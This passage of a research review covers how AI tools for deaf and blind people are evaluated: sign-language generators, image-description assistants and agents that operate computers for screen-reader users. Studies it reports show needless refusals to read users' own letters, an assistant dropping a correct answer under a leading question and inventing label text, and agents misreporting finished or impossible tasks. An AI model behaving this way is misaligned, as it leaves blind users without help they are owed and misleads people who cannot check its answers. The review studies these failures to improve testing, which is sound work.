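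In a separate part of the survey, participants found only 21.1% of the videos easy or very easy to understand when the system had joined recorded signs together, compared with 60.0% when the same image model used skeletons taken directly from a person signing whole sentences. Joining separate signs therefore seems to hurt comprehension more than drawing the signer does, although the joined videos also depended on human-written glosses, which did worst in the table. Some of those glosses came from longer stories and made sense only in context.

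Participants also rated the visual quality of the system's videos as poor or very poor 77.8% of the time. They complained of blurred backgrounds, missing fingers and slow, jerky fingerspelling.

Surprisingly, participants' translations were slightly better without the eyebrow changes, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The test was too weak to show that eyebrows are unimportant in ASL. Each participant saw the three questions twice, once with the eyebrow changes and once without, and had already read the correct English sentence by the second viewing. The grading was also lenient, since a translation that turned a question into a statement could still get 3 out of 4. A better test would show each version to different people and count how many write a question.

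### A signed question and a signed reply

*SignGPT* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a signed question and produces a signed answer. (Brown and colleagues have a separate British project with the same name.) The system first translates the signing into English. A small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, then writes a one-sentence reply, which the system turns into signing. In the test, the system started from body positions that other software had already extracted from the videos, so the test doesn't include errors at that step.

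The researchers ran 1,000 questions from How2Sign, a collection of ASL videos, through their system. They compared it with MotionGPT, a general model of human movement that they had retrained on the same signing. They scored each stage and then the whole system to locate errors. Two of the scores are BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of words, and two come from a model that predicts how much people would like a reply.

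| Stage | Texts compared | SignGPT | MotionGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing to English | Translated question and correct translation (BLEU-4) | 21.8 | 10.3 |
| Writing the reply | Reply and translated question (reply model) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| English to signing | Reply and the signing translated back into English (BLEU-4) | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Whole chain | Signed reply translated back into English, and original question (reply model) | 0.24 | 0.09 |

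The systems look almost equal on the second row because Llama gives a sensible answer to any question it receives, even a mistranslated one, so its fluent reply can hide an earlier error. In one example, MotionGPT translated a question about which colours would look good as a remark about needing little paint, and Llama replied sensibly about paint. When the researchers' software translated the resulting signing back into English, the output was about a line on a man's jaw.

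Errors accumulate when a developer chains stages together, even if each stage is good. If each of the three stages kept the meaning 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, the whole chain would keep it only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The real stages are less accurate than in this example. GPT-4o judged 52.2% of SignGPT's signed replies relevant to the question after software had translated them back into English, compared with 15.7% of MotionGPT's.

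Li and colleagues also recruited 12 Deaf ASL signers aged 20 to 30. Three of them rated each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing which system produced it.

| | SignGPT | MotionGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate answer to the question | 3.67 | 2.71 |
| Smooth movement | 4.35 | 1.26 |

Raters gave SignGPT higher marks for smooth movement than for appropriate answers, which is risky if viewers take fluent signing as a sign of accuracy. The ratings also don't measure how much the raters understood, because nobody asked them what the replies meant. They saw each question with its English translation and judged whether the reply plausibly answered it, so someone who recognised BLUE in a reply to a question about colours could give it a high mark without following the rest.

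MotionGPT's ratings support this suspicion. Its movement scored close to the worst possible, yet its answers scored almost at the middle of the scale. It is therefore more informative to compare SignGPT's 3.67 with MotionGPT's 2.71 than with the bottom of the scale. Including some replies signed by people would have helped show how high a good answer scores.

### Why automatic scores mislead

The usual automatic score for generated signing compares it with a recording of a person signing the same sentence. Software lines up the two movements in time, stretching one where necessary, and averages the distance between matching joints. A left-handed signer could get a bad score for a perfect translation, because the hands would be in the wrong places. Li and colleagues report this distance for the body and hands, so a motionless face would probably not worsen a system's score.

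Image-quality scores have a different weakness, because they may improve greatly while the picture remains bad. After Zhang and colleagues changed how their system draws the skeleton, a standard statistical measure of the distance between the generated and real videos fell from 2,024 to 174, but participants still rated the visual quality as poor most of the time.

Back-translation seems to come closer to measuring meaning. A developer runs the generated signing through a sign-to-text system and compares the output with the original English. But sign-to-text systems often guess, so a back-translation can be right when the signing is unclear, or wrong when the signing is good. Li and colleagues' SignGPT correctly translated a signed question about the colour associated with a pain, and Llama wrote a reply about blue. The back-translation of the signed reply was about picking up a brush with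 fine hairs. Either the signing or the back-translation was wrong, and a developer can't tell which from the score.

The model that generates the signing and the model that translates it back may also share faults. Li and colleagues translated the replies back with another copy of SignGPT, trained on the same ASL videos. This copy might recognise odd movements that the generating model tends to make but that no person would understand. They therefore treat the back-translation scores as clues to where errors arise, not as a main measure of generation. *CNText2Sign and CNSign*, which introduces a Chinese sign language dataset, adds that back-translation doesn't measure whether the body positions are accurate.

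Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of the gap between technical scores and understanding in *Beyond Technical Metrics*. They built a generator for natural Chinese signing and designed a way to evaluate it with four Deaf co-researchers. According to A11y Paradise's summary of the study, the generator got 80.6% of the symbols right in its written notation for signs, but 24 native signers correctly paraphrased only 24.5% of the generated clips.

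They were correct for only 37.6% of the clips signed by people, so the test was hard, perhaps because single sentences lack context. The computer-generated signing scored about two thirds as high, which is still a large shortfall.

Participants also thought they had understood the generated clips better than their paraphrases showed. This "pseudo-understanding", as the Deaf co-researchers called it, casts doubt on studies that rely only on ratings, especially when raters can read the intended sentence. In *Neural Sign Actors* (2023), 15 fluent ASL signers compared generated signing with the English text and scored the signing 5.8 out of 10, against 8.7 for videos of real signers. In *Signs as Tokens* (2024), five ASL signers gave a newer system 5.32 and four Chinese signers gave it 6.45. These ratings may be useful for ranking systems, but because the raters already knew what each video should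 mean, they don't show whether the signing would have been clear without the text.

Liu and colleagues' generator performed worst on negatives and questions, because its facial and head movements did not coincide with the right signs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mental effort of watching the generated signing rose from 32.7 for plain statements to 43.0 for negatives, whereas for human signing it fell. An average over all sentences would hide this difference, and public services can hardly avoid negatives such as "do not board".

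A buyer can run a better test without special software. Deaf signers who haven't seen the text should write or sign what each video means, and other viewers should do the same for videos of a human signer. As with sign-to-text software, the test should include pairs of sentences that differ only in that one is negated or phrased as a question, but each viewer should see only one sentence from each pair.

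### Where deaf organisations would allow it

Developers usually cite the shortage of interpreters. Zhang and colleagues point out that access to skilled interpreters is limited and that few hearing people sign well. Li and colleagues want to spare signers from switching between signing and written text. Some deaf people share these hopes, including a participant in Zhang and colleagues' study who called the technology "super convenient" and couldn't wait for it. Participants suggested using it in places such as the doctor's office, but the survey had asked them to imagine a nearly perfect version.

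In the report *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Venade, 2025), the European Union of the Deaf (EUD) accepts AI as a complement to interpreters where appropriate, but never as a replacement. It wants deaf people to keep the right to a human interpreter, above all in court, medical appointments, education, employment, political life and emergencies. It also says signers should know when they are watching AI-generated content and be able to complain and get a remedy in their own sign language. Finally, it calls for separate written permission before anyone copies a person's face or signing style in an avatar.

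The EUD's main worry is that organisations will buy avatars because they cost less than interpreters, so its argument doesn't depend only on the poor quality of today's avatars. A hospital that owns a cheap avatar has a reason to stop booking interpreters, even if the developer sold it as a stopgap. The World Federation of the Deaf and the World Association of Sign Language Interpreters raised a similar concern in a joint statement in 2018, which warned against premature use of signing avatars, according to A11y Paradise's *Sign Language and Technology*.

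Developers can argue that an avatar is better than nothing when no interpreter is available. This is fair for a late platform change at a railway station, where the alternative may be a loudspeaker announcement. The argument is weaker for a medical appointment, where the hospital can use a remote interpreter or postpone, and where a convincing mistranslation may be worse than an obvious lack of access. Li and colleagues say that systems like theirs should complement interpreters in high-stakes settings, so the disagreement is mostly about whether buyers will respect that limit.

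Signers in Liu and colleagues' study made much the same distinction as the EUD. Eighteen of the 24 accepted generated signing for low-stakes information, such as announcements in shopping centres and on public transport, but rejected it for medical instructions and personal communication. The distinction can still be hard to apply, because the same system may have to announce both train delays and evacuations.

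### Whose signing the systems copy

Deaf researchers have also objected to how the field chooses its problems. In 2024, Desai and colleagues published a paper on systemic biases in sign language AI. The title includes the phrase "Deaf-Led Call to Reevaluate Research Agendas". Zhang and colleagues cite the paper for the view that groups with linguistic knowledge and real knowledge of deaf communities are best placed to do sign language AI research.

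A related criticism is that the tools embed hearing people's norms. *Cripping AI* notes that some long-standing datasets consist of interpreters' signing and asks whom the technology mainly serves. Brown and colleagues say the source matters because an interpreter on live television leaves things out when rushed, can't stop to repair a misunderstanding, and is likely to rely on stock phrases. Hearing interpreters may also follow the structure of the spoken text more closely than deaf interpreters do.

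An avatar that perfectly matched Chinese television interpreters would get an excellent automatic score, but most deaf viewers could not follow it. Tang, Chang and colleagues (2023) cite a survey of more than 10,000 deaf Chinese people in which only about 8% could follow the interpreting on official television news. The interpreters used Signed Chinese, which puts signs in the order of spoken Chinese.

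The EUD wants developers to train only on native deaf signers and never on interpreters. That would rule out the German weather forecasts that Li and colleagues used to train one version of SignGPT. It would also leave developers with much less data, because interpreted broadcasts are plentiful and recordings of deaf people in conversation are scarce. Even in the main research collection of British Sign Language, experts have labelled only about 15% of the video. Brown and colleagues aim to build tools that speed up the labelling, use more deaf conversation and have qualified deaf translators judge the results. This seems better than defending the old data, but their project is still under way and they have not yet shown that it works.

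Critics would also change what developers build. *Cripping AI* favours sign language dictionaries, wikis and tools that help hearing people learn to sign, so that deaf people don't have to do all the adapting. In *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies*, Tang and Piper (2026) studied 13 deaf Chinese creators of online videos and propose basing translation systems on how deaf people translate. Li and colleagues summarise the findings, saying that translation for these creators includes thinking about the audience and repeatedly repairing what doesn't work. A generator that converts each sentence only once doesn't consider the audience or revise its translation.

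However, many signers do want machine translation. *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI*, a survey summarised by A11y Paradise, found that 90% of ASL signers prioritised real-time translation from signing into speech. Machine-learning practitioners were most interested in "sign language understanding", which only 10% of the signers chose, and 74% of the practitioners wrongly believed that ASL is universal. The survey supports the complaint about who sets the agenda, but not the idea that mainly hearing people want translation. Translating signing into speech would let signers address hearing people in ASL, whereas an avatar mostly delivers hearing people's messages to signers.

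### Avatars already in use

Before these disputes were settled, several major Chinese television channels used avatars to translate live coverage of the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics and Paralympics into signing, according to Sixth Tone (2025), an English-language Chinese news site. Alibaba launched an avatar called Xiaomo for the Asian Para Games in Hangzhou, and China Mobile and Migu Video produced another for the 2022 football World Cup.

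Sixth Tone reports that few of those involved asked what deaf viewers thought. Tang and Piper describe strong scepticism in deaf communities towards avatars and automatic translation. Neither source measures how much viewers understood. The launches therefore show that the technology can run on live television, but not that it gave deaf people access to the commentary.

Sports commentary is low-stakes but difficult, because it is fast and unpredictable. Station announcements are a more promising use, since most repeat the same few sentences with a different time, place or platform number. An operator could record a deaf signer for the fixed parts, have deaf viewers check how the variable parts fit in, and use the generator only for announcements that someone has checked.

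## Checking image descriptions given to blind users

A blind person can't compare a description with the photo, so someone else has to check it, and the usual tests do this badly. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a review of these tests by Anders Søgaard, who studies language processing at the University of Copenhagen, and his colleagues. Most of the tests used well-composed pictures taken by sighted people, with short questions and obvious answers. Blind people's photos are often blurred or badly framed, and many of their questions come only after the first description.

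### Photos as blind people take them

Garg, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, measured how much a test on clean photos can miss. They chose 1,859 pictures of household products from VizWiz, a collection of photos taken by blind people. In 729 of them, the product was sharp, upright and fully in view. The other 1,130 had flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation, but sighted people could still tell what the product was.

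Four researchers checked the models' descriptions by hand. A description counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety and contained no serious error.

| Model | Clean photos | Flawed photos | Photos with several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

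GPT-4.1 failed on one clean photo in 66 and on one flawed photo in four. Blur reduced its accuracy more than rotation did, and the two together brought it down to 57.3%. Testing only on clean photos can also lead to choosing the wrong model. Molmo matched Llama on clean photos but scored eight points lower on flawed ones.

The 25% failure rate includes omissions as well as false statements. For example, the researchers failed descriptions that left "& Friends" out of the name of a sweet, Lemonhead & Friends. But they removed any photo whose product they couldn't identify themselves, so the test excludes the photos on which an assistant should decline to answer. All four models now have successors, but the dataset is available, so a tester can repeat the comparison.

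Asking users for better photos doesn't solve the problem. In March 2025, Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who use AI to identify products. About two thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part, and most needed two or three attempts. Microsoft's Seeing AI beeps to help people bring an object into view, but 27 of the 41 people who commented on this feature had complaints or mixed feelings. One called it "a game of hot and cold". Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why an app had rejected a photo.

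### The diary study

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues provide the fullest record of what happens after the first description. Their 20 participants, all experienced users of image-description apps, made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions in two weeks. The app they used ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two thirds of the use was at home. People checked medicine doses, cooking times and whether a sausage was done. A Paralympic athlete used the app to make sure her guide dog was still beside the treadmill, and a sculptor asked how his clay pieces would look to a sighted person.

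The researchers graded first descriptions and later answers on different scales. A description got 3 if the photo supported everything in it, 2 if it contained one hallucination and 1 if it contained more than one. The average was 2.9, and 91.8% of descriptions had no hallucinations.

For each question, they first decided whether the photo had enough evidence to answer it. A photo can show whether a cat is asleep, for example, but not what it is feeling. They judged 549 questions answerable and sorted the app's responses to these into seven grades.

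| Grade | Meaning | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete and free of errors | 311 (56.6%) |
| Partially correct | Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 (6.4%) |
| Partially incorrect | True and false information mixed | 43 (7.8%) |
| Incorrect | Only false information | 79 (14.4%) |
| Abstained | The app said it could not provide the information | 59 (10.8%) |
| Ignored | Unrelated information | 4 (0.7%) |
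| No response | Technical failure | 18 (3.3%) |

The two incorrect grades add up to the 22.2% that the researchers report as containing false information. Leaving out refusals and failures gives a more useful figure for someone who has just heard an answer: 26% of the 468 questions the app answered got an answer that was at least partly false.

Questions about text and graphics were the most common kind and had the worst results. The app hallucinated in its answers to 54 of 156 such questions (34.6%) and refused to answer 28. Of the answers it did give, 46% contained something false. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as 100 mg for 200 mg, a wrong address or a wrong cooking time. The app did much better on colours, shapes and other visible features, where 77.1% of its answers were correct.

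The follow-up questions were harder than the first description, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o describes well and converses badly. The first description was a single sentence and lost no marks for leaving things out. "A bottle of tablets on a table" would get full marks without the dose. The follow-up questions asked for the details that the sentence had skipped, which are harder to read. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to prefer a plausible answer to admitting doubt. That may be right, but the diary study didn't test it.

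Participants rated their trust in the information at 3.76 out of 5 on average. They gave one of the two lowest ratings to only 26 of the 446 rated entries (6%). These low ratings usually followed errors that the participant noticed immediately. The app gave one person the wrong position for a button on a car stereo, and it told another that a cheese had no visible blue mould when a friend nearby could see some. So the ratings mostly reflect the errors that people noticed.

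The gap between trust and accuracy is probably smaller than the two averages suggest, because people also rated entries where they asked no questions, and the description alone was usually right. A tester could measure the gap more directly by comparing trust in entries that contain a false answer with trust in entries that don't. If trust is the same in both, users can't detect the errors.

### Live video

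With live video, a user can move the camera and ask again without retaking a photo. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, eight blind or low-vision people tried the video mode that OpenAI released in December 2024. The nine tasks included comparing groceries, finding an umbrella in a room and working out how to describe their location to a driver.

The mode worked well when the scene was still and the answer was in view. It correctly identified which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When glare hid a label, it told the participant to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that this had worked and read the text.

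It did much worse once anything moved, because it spoke only in reply to the user. One man asked it to tell him when the main label of a spice bottle came into view as he turned it. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. A woman looking for the umbrella had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times. Another participant said he doubted that it would describe anything new unless he asked. It said it would, but it described one view and then nothing more as he moved the camera, which shows why an assistant's claims about its own abilities need to be tested.

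The directions were mostly wrong or unclear. ChatGPT mentioned a nonexistent staircase behind one participant and sent others back to places they had already searched. It also said encouraging things like "You're almost there!" to people who were going the wrong way. One participant worried about hearing that just before stepping off an edge. The app showed a warning against using it for live navigation, but the warning vanished quickly and screen readers couldn't read it.

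Some participants got useful help by combining the descriptions with their own senses. A woman with a little sight in one eye couldn't make out the glass doors of a building. She found the entrance by following ChatGPT's instruction to head for the bright area and by listening for people coming in.

ChatGPT also kept asking people to look for themselves. When a participant wanted the ingredients on two seasoning bottles, it listed what such seasonings usually contain and then asked whether she could read the label. When asked about the calories in a carton of juice, it guessed 150 to 170 and suggested checking the label. The cartons in the study had 35 or 100 calories. Several participants told it that they were blind, but this usually didn't help. Testers can easily count these requests to look, and a product for blind users should not make any.

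The researchers give no success rates because they designed the tasks for exploration. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does give scores, based on 761 first-person videos. Blind people recorded 530 of these, and sighted annotators imitated blind users in the rest. GPT-5, the best model overall, scored 62.9 for answering questions and 51.7 for guiding someone step by step, but only 21.9 for warning them unprompted about things like stairs and obstacles. It scored 8.7 for pedestrian traffic lights.

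GPT-5 also graded the answers and the guidance, including its own, so its lead over other models on those two tasks is open to doubt. For the warnings, the researchers gave the commercial models one frame at a time, and a product designed for live video might do better. But the three open models built for continuous video scored far lower, at 3.1 or less. Liu and colleagues also found that models still treated the user as sighted, for instance by saying "pick it up" without saying where the object was. Anyone who repeats this test on a newer assistant should count false alarms too, since people will switch off an assistant that warns them constantly.

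### How blind people check an answer

The easiest checks use the other senses. Users can smell or feel whether fruit is ripe, and holding a pair of boots is enough to correct a description of them as food, a mistake reported to Garg and colleagues. But a can of pears feels the same as a can of peaches, and an app confused the two for a respondent whose husband is severely allergic to peaches.

Experience also helps users notice errors, though sometimes late. One respondent knew an app had misread a medicine because she had never been prescribed anything by that name. Another became suspicious only because a prescription was taking far too long to finish, and then rang the pharmacy.

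Some people check a description by questioning the assistant, but this can make it abandon a correct answer. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, ChatGPT correctly told a participant that her two spray bottles were ruby grapefruit. When she asked whether it was sure they weren't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer, claimed that the label said so, and apologised for its earlier "mistake". A question that suggests an answer is therefore a poor check. It is safer to start a new conversation and ask again without the suggestion. Testers should challenge some correct answers by suggesting a wrong one, and record how often the assistant changes its answer.

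A second app gives less protection than it seems to. Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models at the time of Garg and colleagues' study, so they may well have shared their errors. Even unrelated models can agree on a wrong answer. Shown a badly framed pack of Sprite Zero, the models from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI all called it Pepsi. (GPT-4.1 said Dr Pepper.)

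The remaining option is to ask a sighted person, but more than half of the survey respondents said that they "rarely" or never do this to check a product description. A professional service such as Aira can cost $65 a month, and volunteers aren't always available. Asking someone also means giving up some privacy. When personal privacy matters most, 56% of respondents would mostly or always use AI alone, often to avoid embarrassment, but 53% lean towards a person when safety matters most. Medicine labels can raise both concerns, and 45% said they mainly rely on AI to read them.

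Checking adds to the time it takes to get an answer. Nearly half of the respondents needed two to four minutes to get one with the tool they used most, and another fifth needed five to nine. Understandably, people check less as they gain confidence. One participant in the diary study gradually stopped cross-checking because the answers kept turning out right. That is sensible after good descriptions of a room, but it puts the user at risk if a later answer about a dose is wrong.

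Nobody knows how many errors blind users miss in daily life, because they can report only the ones they discover. The best clue is an earlier experiment by Hong and Kacorri, cited by Garg and colleagues. Blind participants used a prototype to identify ordinary foods, such as soft drinks and crisps, and noticed only half of its mistakes, even when they tried more than once. If users catch only half of the mistakes, the abstention threshold worked out earlier for a medicine dose is still 98%.

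### Whether newer models decline to answer

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen tested this in September 2026 with 300 questions about photos. Half were unanswerable, mostly because the relevant detail was too small, hidden or outside the picture. The researchers removed questions whose wording gave away whether they had an answer. They then asked each model every question as written and, separately, asked only whether the photo showed enough to answer it.

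| Model | Declined unanswerable questions, asked normally | Recognised them when asked to judge | Wrongly judged answerable questions unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

The models could usually detect that a photo lacked the evidence needed to answer a question, but they answered anyway unless asked about it. A developer could have the model check whether the photo can answer each question before responding. Whether that would help depends on the figures in the last column and on how often users ask questions that the photo can't answer.

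In the diary study, 77 of the 626 questions (12%) were unanswerable. If a user asked 100 questions in that proportion and the models behaved as they did in the test, then without the extra step they would make up answers to between nine and eleven of the 12 unanswerable questions. With the extra step, GPT-5.4 mini would correctly decline 11 of the 12 and needlessly decline about nine of the other 88. Gemini 3.8 Flash would correctly decline all 12 but needlessly decline about 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 would needlessly decline about 54, and few people would keep using an app that turned down more than half of their questions.

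These figures are rough, since the photos weren't taken by blind people and a language model wrote the questions. A person who checked 100 of the questions and their labels found 93 fully correct. The three models are also their makers' smaller, cheaper ones. Training seems to help. With He and Chen's method, a small open model correctly chose whether to answer or decline 86% of the time, up from 57%. Its training examples included 1,703 unanswerable photos from VizWiz.

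There is less evidence about the largest models. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 522 tasks with the pictures and videos removed. One task was to explain what had created a muddy channel and give visible evidence for the answer. The model described torn-away banks with exposed roots, although it had received no image. The researchers chose this and three similar examples to show how a model can pass by luck. The examples show that a leading model of late 2026 can still invent visual details, but they don't measure how often it does.

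Søgaard's group asked 106 people about their needs, then built its own test, which included unanswerable tasks. The researchers tried 13 freely available models on five sets of tasks. According to Hildebrandt, the models answered the hardest questions most confidently, even when the picture or video didn't contain enough information. Most models struggled to read braille from a photo, and they recognised everyday objects more readily than the equipment that blind people use. Her article appeared in April 2026, but the group had presented the study in 2025, and she doesn't report how often the models declined to answer. The article is more useful as a guide to what a test should include than as evidence about today's products.

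### Refusing to read the user's own post

An assistant can also refuse when it should answer. All 59 refusals in the diary study's table were to questions that the photo could answer, so each time the user missed something a sighted person could have read or seen. In most of the 28 refusals involving text, the model refused because it treated the content as sensitive.

The refusals followed no consistent rule. The app wouldn't read the details on one participant's envelope, but it transcribed another's letter in full, including the salary payments. It repeatedly refused to describe gender or eye colour to one participant, but told two others what they themselves looked like. Another participant got a description of a man, apparently only because a slip in his wording, "Discord a man there", got past the filter.

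Some caution is reasonable because a model can't tell whose letter or face is in the picture. But refusing to read a blind person's own mail to them doesn't protect their privacy, because they then have to show the letter to someone else, which many blind people use AI to avoid.

The same app was cautious about text it could read, but when text was unreadable it gave confident-sounding answers instead of declining. A single refusal rate would not show this, so a tester should count needless refusals separately from justified ones. The test photos should include invented letters, payslips and prescriptions, with each question worded in several ways.

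### Nine behaviours for a visual assistant

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviours to deal with these failures:

- **Neutral language:** say "a slice of pepperoni pizza" and leave out "delicious-looking".
- **Agreed ways of communicating:** ask early on whether the user prefers short or long descriptions.
- **Attention to the goal:** find out what the user is trying to do, confirm it, and describe what matters for that.
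- **Help with the camera:** give instructions that a blind person can follow, such as turning a can slowly until a sound plays.
- **Complete information:** offer a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving out whatever is uncertain.
- **Awareness of context:** remember what the user can do, and adapt when their hands are full, for example.
- **Privacy protection:** point out that an address is in view and let the user decide whether to include it.
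- **Open uncertainty:** state how confident the answer is and what limits it.
- **Handing over:** send the user to a better source when the assistant lacks the knowledge.

The privacy proposal would have solved the problem with the envelope, because it leaves the choice to the envelope's owner. The preference for a best guess is harder to accept as a general rule. One participant in the diary study wanted estimates with caveats, but one in the live-video study preferred no information to misleading information. Both preferences are reasonable, and the choice between them should depend on the stakes, as with the abstention threshold.

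Users also have to be able to act on a caveat. In one of the researchers' examples, the assistant says that a cake appears to be chocolate and tells the user to check the label for allergens such as nuts, but a blind person may need the assistant to read that label. In another, much better example, the assistant is moderately confident that some fruit is ripe and suggests feeling and smelling it before eating.

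## Testing agents that operate a computer for screen-reader users

An agent that misunderstands a screen may alter a document or leave a form half filled in, and a blind user then has to find the damage with a screen reader. Besides counting completed tasks, a test for these users should therefore record what the agent changed before it failed and whether it reported the result accurately.

### Three weeks of everyday commands

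The fullest record of blind people using an agent comes from Kodandaram and colleagues. Eight people aged 24 to 68 installed OLLA, the researchers' accessible agent, on their own Windows computers. They could open it from any program with a keyboard shortcut and make requests in ordinary language. At each step, OLLA gives the model a screenshot, the accessibility tree and a short history of its actions. It gives audio feedback after every action and stops when the model marks the task as done.

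The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Zoom. OLLA used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and the researchers later gave the same commands to four other models. They graded an attempt as partly complete if the agent took at least one necessary step but didn't finish, and as a failure if it made no useful progress, produced a wrong result or got stuck in an endless loop.

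| Model | Success | Partly complete | Failure | Steps done in partly complete attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 53.0% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be due to chance, and Claude completed more commands than GPT-5 in Excel, OneNote and File Explorer. The program affected the results more than the choice between these two models did. GPT-5 completed 65% of the commands in Calculator but 35% of those in OneNote, so someone who works mostly in one program should test the agent in that program.

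The comparison isn't perfectly even, because GPT-5 worked live on the participants' computers while the other models started from freshly opened programs. Many of the 1,258 commands were variations on the same request, leaving 304 different tasks. The researchers had encouraged everyone to give at least ten commands a day, so people may have delegated some tasks mainly for the study.

These rates probably overstate how much of the participants' everyday work the agent could have done, because some participants did not give it sensitive tasks and stopped delegating others that had failed repeatedly.

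All five models now have successors, which may do better. OLLA's code and the commands are public, so a tester can try them on a current model.

### Where a half-finished task stops

The last column of the table shows what the researchers call step progress. Four people first did each task themselves to find the smallest number of necessary steps, *r*. If the agent completed *c* of them before it broke down, then

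$$\text{step progress} = \frac{c}{r}$$

Step progress is useful to developers who want to know how far an agent got, but it doesn't measure how much of the work the user can keep. Suppose saving a Word file as a PDF takes five steps: opening the File menu, choosing Export, choosing PDF, entering a name and pressing Save. An agent that does everything except press Save has a step progress of 80%, but the user has no PDF. If the task were to type five numbers into a table, 80% would mean four were in place.

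If the agent stops with the Save box still open, a sighted person can see the box, press the button and move on. A blind person may know only that the agent has stopped, and has to work out whether a box is open, where the keyboard focus is and which parts of the document have changed. Repeating the whole command is risky because the agent may redo the steps that worked the first time and insert a second table or footer.

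A failure that changes nothing is often easier to deal with than a task left 80% complete. Kodandaram and colleagues count such cases and wrong results together as failures, so a tester should record separately whether the agent left anything changed.

### How the agents went wrong

The researchers also labelled the causes of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful attempts. One attempt could have several causes, so the shares overlap. The examples come from the traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did.

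| Cause | Share of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misplaced controls | 24.6% | Looked for Protect Document under Word's Home tab, when it was under Review |
| Hidden menus | 21.4% | Stopped at the limit of the visible grid when asked for a 15-by-15 table |
| Habit | 17.1% | Followed the usual route to insert a comment, though this screen had a direct button |
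| Dropped requirements | 14.9% | Put a page number on the right of the footer instead of in the centre |
| Not recognising the end | 12.7% | Added a new Excel sheet, then kept adding more |
| Falling back on a default | 11.4% | Inserted the first pie chart on offer instead of a 3D one |
| Losing track of earlier steps | 10.2% | Created a new sheet but couldn't return to the previous one |
| Working across two programs | 7.4% | Copied a chart in Excel but never switched to Word to paste it |
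| Faulty formulas or ranges | 5.9% | Wrote an incomplete formula for the average of ten cells or fewer |

Kodandaram and colleagues reported dropped requirements (20.6%) and failures to recognise the end of the task (17.6%) as shares of partly completed attempts only. The table converts both percentages to the same base as its other figures.

A simple program could catch some of the invented controls by rejecting any action that names a control missing from the accessibility tree. It couldn't catch the page number placed on the right, because the agent chose the wrong setting in a real control. A user might not notice the mistake either, since the page number is there, just in the wrong position.

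The study doesn't report separate percentages for two other errors that could badly mislead a user. In one, someone asked for a Word file as a PDF, and the agent opened the export option and selected PDF but never pressed the final Save button. A user following its progress would reasonably think the PDF existed.

In the other case, a participant wanted custom margins in Word. The agents could usually set the margins to "Narrow", which appears as soon as the Margins menu opens, but custom margins require opening a dialog box with several fields. The agent didn't find it and reported that no matching option existed. A sighted user could open the menu and see that this was false, but a blind user who believes the report will stop looking and may avoid asking for custom margins in future. Testers should therefore include some impossible requests and check whether the agent can tell them apart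 from features that are hard to find.

### Choices made without the user

An agent can also finish a task in a way the user wouldn't have chosen. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, had four blind or low-vision people use TaxyAI, an open-source browser agent, for everyday tasks over one week. Of the 576 requests that were possible to carry out, the agent reported completing 484. The researchers checked those reports:

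- In 189 cases (39%), the agent had done what the user asked.
- In 113 cases (23%), it had simply failed, for example by adding the "cheapest" product to the cart without sorting the products by price.
- In 182 cases (38%), the request had left something open and the agent had decided it without asking.

Many of the open requests lacked a detail such as a travel date. In others, several options fitted equally well. For example, one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and several flavours shared the lowest price. The researchers strictly counted the agent's choice as wrong in these cases, even if the user might have liked it. But in follow-up interviews, participants said that in 95% of such situations they hadn't known there was a choice. That figure is rough, because it comes from four people who each did a few tasks.

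The participants liked the agent's speed. In the interviews, a task took an average of 42 seconds with the agent and 217 with a screen reader alone. Whether this saves time depends on how long the checking takes. If an agent succeeds 52.5% of the time, as GPT-5 did in OLLA, and the user redoes every failed task by hand, the average task takes

$$42 + 0.475 \times 217 \approx 145 \text{ seconds}$$

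plus the time spent checking results and undoing mistakes. The agent is worth using only if that extra work takes less than 72 seconds per task on average. The figures come from different studies, but they show how checking can use up most of a fivefold gain in speed.

### How Morae decides when to pause

Peng and colleagues then built Morae, a version of the same agent that pauses when the user has left a choice open. It uses GPT-4o and goes through three stages at each step:

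1. It picks out the actions that involve the user's preferences or uncover information needed for a choice, and does these before it considers pausing. For the sparkling water, it first has to sort the products by price.
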